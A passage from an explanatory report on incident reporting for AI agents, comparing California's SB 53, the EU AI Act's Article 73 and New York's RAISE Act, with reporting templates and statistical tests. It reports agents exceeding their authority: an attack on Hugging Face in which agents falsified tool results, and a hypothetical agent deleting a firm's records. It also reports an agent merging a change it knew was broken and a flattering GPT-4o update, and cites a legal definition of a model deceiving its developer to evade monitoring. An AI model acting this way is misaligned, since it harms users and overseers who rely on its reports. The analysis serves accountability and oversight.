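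He keeps other losses separate, as the PocketOS case suggested. He estimates the agents used 1.7 to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text AI companies charge by) on the failures, but couldn't match them to particular runs. He also lost the evening and upgraded his coding agent subscription from $100 to $200 to keep the agent working.

That same night, an agent merged a change that it had already identified as broken. Another change reversed the merge a minute later. If the agent could still see its own warning, it seems to have failed to use information in its context.

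Zabriskie's own incident log requires an estimate of what each incident wasted. The estimate is worth asking for, but making it compulsory caused more tests to fail that night, because older entries had no estimate and the database rejected them. An earlier safeguard, a compulsory check meant to slow Meiklejohn's agents down, had also caused problems. It missed every real bug and blocked him from restoring an earlier version of the app during an outage, and he removed it.

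## Where a harmed person can report, and who is obliged to

Wu, Takase Studios and Meiklejohn chose to write about their own failures. Some companies are now legally required to report theirs, and in California, members of the public can also send reports to the state. The table shows the rules as of December 2026 under California's SB 53, Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act.

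| | SB 53 | Article 73 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
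| What counts | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
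| What the form asks | Four items | A long template, published as a draft | The same four items |
| Can the public submit? | Yes | No, but anyone can complain of a breach of the Act | Yes |
| Are reports public? | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

### What the two states count as an incident

Both state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Only the largest AI companies do this. Under California's law, any frontier developer has to report incidents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Davis Polk, a law firm, reads New York's law the same way. CalMatters (2025) writes that California's law targets only companies with $500 million in annual revenue, but that threshold applies only to the law's heavier duties.

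SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves this term for single events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
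- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's definitions follow these closely. The New York State Senate bill also excludes harm a model does in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. Agents always work with other software, so a developer could try to use this exclusion, but would struggle to argue that a model contributed nothing when it wrote the harmful command.

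The threshold is very high. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's government said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it. The definition supports that reading, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident comes closest because the agents had falsified some tool results, but the state would also have had to find a greater risk of catastrophe.

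In August, OpenAI asked California for a wider law. It wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose further safeguards by 16 November, but his order created no duties by itself. In their submissions, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported reporting cases where a model gets round safeguards or exceeds its authority, according to the Russian article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

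### What the state forms ask

Cal OES already offers California's portal to both developers and the public on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where it promises confidentiality. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

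These questions suit a developer much better than a victim. On 16 July Hugging Face could have given the date and described the intrusion, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible, so it couldn't have answered the fourth question. The second question requires the reporter to apply a legal definition. None of the four questions specifically covers what the agent was doing, what information it had or what the incident cost, though a careful reporter could include all of this in the statement.

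New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act on incidents, requires the state's office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review reports from the public. California's law makes the same distinction. Under either law, a member of the public could therefore file a good report that no official ever reads.

California and New York both exempt these reports from public records requests, so other victims will not read them. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

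### How the 2026 amendments affect Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. A provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work. High-risk systems include those for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products.

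*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendments did not change its starting date of 2 August 2026.

But the first of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Providers therefore have a duty to report incidents involving a class of systems whose definition doesn't yet apply. The most likely reading is that nobody has to report anything under Article 73 until December 2027, though the regulation doesn't state this and an authority could conceivably disagree.

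Even then, the amended Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market from the rule until someone significantly changes their design. The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident has also been postponed, so providers may not hear of some incidents.

In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55 of the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

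A harmed person can't file a report under Article 73. Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority, but the complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, and an agent can do a lot of damage without its provider breaking any rule. The amendments put the AI Office in charge of most cases where the same company made both the model and the system. The AI Office can investigate after a complaint and order a company to keep its data and documents, which could preserve an activity log that the company would otherwise delete after 30 days.

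### A small firm whose agent deletes its customer records

Suppose a firm with twelve employees asks a coding agent to remove duplicate entries from its database. The agent deletes every customer record, and there is no backup. Nobody is hurt, but the firm loses $40,000 in orders.

No one would have to report the deletion under SB 53. The firm isn't a frontier developer, and although the company that trained the model is one, the deletion caused no death or injury and the loss is far less than $1 billion. The firm could use the public portal, but it couldn't honestly explain why the event qualifies. The same will be true in New York from January. The wider reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI support might cover the deletion, since the agent exceeded its authority, but the developer could report it only after learning of it.

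Article 73 wouldn't require a report either, even once it fully applies, because a general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system. The draft guidance does count "unexpected behaviors" as a possible incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, and a wrong deletion surely fits that description.

The answer could change if the system was built to sort job applications and deleted the candidates' records. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the provider would have to report the deletion if it seriously harmed property or breached rules that protect fundamental rights. Losing personal data might well count as such a breach.

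In the EU, the original firm may have to report the deletion under the General Data Protection Regulation, which treats the accidental loss of personal data through a security failure as a breach. The firm would have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It would have to describe the data and the people affected, but wouldn't have to explain how the agent went wrong.

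None of the three AI rules requires a company to tell the person harmed. The Australian government, for example, would not have heard about the Medicare portal any sooner under them.

### The Georgetown and OECD templates

The reporting framework proposed by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, would accept a far wider range of reports, whether mandatory, voluntary or from citizens. All three routes would draw on one list of components, so an official could compare a company's report with a victim's. CSET wants the list to include:

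- the type of incident
- the nature and severity of the harm
- technical data
- the organisations and people affected
- the context and circumstances in which the incident unfolded.

The state forms leave nearly all of this to the short statement. The firm in the example could describe the harm, the circumstances and the people affected, but it could give only part of the technical data, because the system prompt and the filters belong to the vendor. CSET expects such gaps in a first report, and the independent agency it proposes would look for the missing facts. In CSET's list, "context" means the setting of the incident, not the information the model had when it acted. A form built on the list would still need separate questions about whether that information was missing, unused or false.

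The OECD published a template, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, and the system's task and output. They are much closer to CSET's list than to the four items in the state laws. The template is meant to let countries compare incidents while keeping their own laws, so it doesn't specify who must report or who should investigate. The European Commission wants its rules to align with the OECD's work.

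A common format would help most when several parties report the same event. If Crane, Railway and Cursor had all filled in the same fields about PocketOS, a reader could have found their disagreement about the backups in minutes. But a common format doesn't oblige anyone to report. CSET's proposal depends on a legislature deciding which incidents must be reported, and under a threshold like California's, reporting ordinary deletions would remain voluntary.

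### How many small reports can reveal a systematic problem

An official can learn little about whether a product is faulty from one report of a deleted database. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part method for learning from many such reports.

1. People affected by one particular system report their experiences with it whenever they like. An administrator decides which system this is and who may report. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity.
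2. The administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
3. Certain patterns trigger action. A developer might go back to an earlier version, a hospital might tell its staff when not to use a tool, and a charity might prepare a lawsuit.

Dai and colleagues contrast two existing American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and makes the bank respond, but doesn't analyse the complaints together. Academics who have done this analysis found worrying trends. The vaccine reporting system VAERS looks for side effects that people report more often than expected. Doctors first noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

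In earlier work, Dai and colleagues developed a test of whether any group files more than its share of the reports. It could be adapted to agents as follows, with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks involve a cloud database. The share of reports that should come from those tasks is

share of reports = (s × h × r) / (s × h × r + 1 − s)

where s is their share of all tasks (0.1), h is how many times more often the agent fails in them, and r is how many times more readily their users report a failure. If database tasks fail no more often than others (h = 1) but their users are twice as likely to report (r = 2), the expected share is 0.2 / 1.1, or 18%.

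Suppose that 30% of the reports are about database tasks. Then h × r is about 3.9. If r is at most 2, the agent fails at least 1.9 times as often in database tasks as in other tasks, and the vendor should find out why. To reach this conclusion, the administrator needs only s and a limit on r. They don't need the total number of tasks or the share of failures that people report, which are the two unknowns that make most catalogues useless for estimating rates.

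Reports keep arriving, so the administrator will want to check them repeatedly. If an ordinary test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, running it on 20 separate batches gives a 64% chance of at least one. Dai and colleagues therefore favour sequential tests, which limit the risk over the whole period. A simple one starts with a score of 1. Each report about a database task multiplies the score by 30/18.2, or 1.65, and every other report multiplies it by 70/81.8, or 0.86. The administrator raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true share of reports about database tasks is 18% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true share is 30%, it takes about 75 reports on average to raise the alarm.

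### What the statistics assume

The result depends heavily on the limit for r. If users of cloud databases are four times as likely to report as other users, perhaps because they are professional developers who lose more, they will supply 31% of the reports even when the agent fails them no more often than it fails others. Dai and colleagues recognise that an administrator must either assume how far reporting rates differ or find out, for instance by checking some of the reports, and they cite methods for estimating the differences.

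The administrator also needs to know s. A vendor can read it from its own records, but a charity would have to ask the vendor or run a survey. The simple test above also assumes that people report independently. Crane's post had millions of views, and a burst of reports from database users who had read it could have set off a false alarm.

Agents raise a further difficulty because someone has to choose in advance which system a collection of reports will cover, and one failure can involve several. The deletion at PocketOS involved Cursor's software, Anthropic's model and Railway's API. A collection about Cursor might have received one report of a deleted volume. A collection about Railway could have received two within a fortnight, including one from the customer who had deleted a volume by hand, and these would have pointed more directly to the delete command. Forms should therefore ask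 for every product involved, so that an administrator can group the reports in more than one way.

Dai and colleagues call some of their own examples speculative, and in June 2025 they knew of no mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems. The closest thing to a trial happened informally, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and so many people complained on X that OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. That problem was easy to notice and funny to share. A fault that affects a few hundred small firms would probably not get such attention, which is a good argument for a more systematic mechanism.

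### Objections to wider reporting

Companies complain about the burden of reporting, with some reason. Latham & Watkins call the EU's draft template extensive and the deadlines short. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks, a final report within 60 days of resolution, and records kept for at least five years. Legislators have made some concessions. Both states can accept reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, and act legal notes that a provider may group similar incidents in the EU. For individuals, the burden is mostly effort, and Dai and colleagues suggest a report button at the end of each interaction. A button would bring in more reports, but with less detail, so someone would still need to contact people who report serious cases.

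Liability is harder to address. An authority may have to act against the product within seven days of receiving a report under Article 73, and Latham & Watkins list recalls, withdrawals and bans among the possible measures. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. A company that is unsure whether its agent caused an incident therefore has a reason to decide that it didn't. Pilots get penalties waived in return for reporting, but none of these laws offers companies a similar waiver.

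Confidentiality removes part of the risk, since a customer can't get the report through a records request. Individuals also can't sue under New York's law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That protects developers, but a victim who suspects an unreported incident has to depend on the attorney general. SB 53 protects certain frontier developers' employees who report, but not an employee of the twelve-person firm who reports the deletion against the owner's wishes.

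A public reporting form will attract some false reports. Dai and colleagues take this risk seriously, citing review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. They argue that only a working system can show how bad the problem is, and that designers can adjust what they ask for and reward. Statistics offer little protection against an organised campaign, because fifty coordinated reports look like a real pattern. A conversation identifier would help a developer check that the event took place, but an outside administrator would need the developer's cooperation to use it. A government office also has to sort good reports from bad. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make.

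Reports can also disclose secrets belonging to the company or to people whose data the agent handled. The states therefore publish only yearly summaries, which protect trade secrets but don't warn the twelve-person firm about a product before it buys. Aggregated reporting allows a better compromise in some cases. For the test above, users would only need to report whether the task involved a cloud database, so they could file without sharing a log, and the administrator could publish the result within days. Finding the cause would still require logs, but only from a few people who agreed to provide them.

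The last objection is that nobody may act on the results. A developer that runs its own collection can ignore or hide an unwelcome finding. An outside administrator can't change the product and may run out of money, as Dai and colleagues admit. One project they mention, the browser extension UberCheats, has already disappeared.
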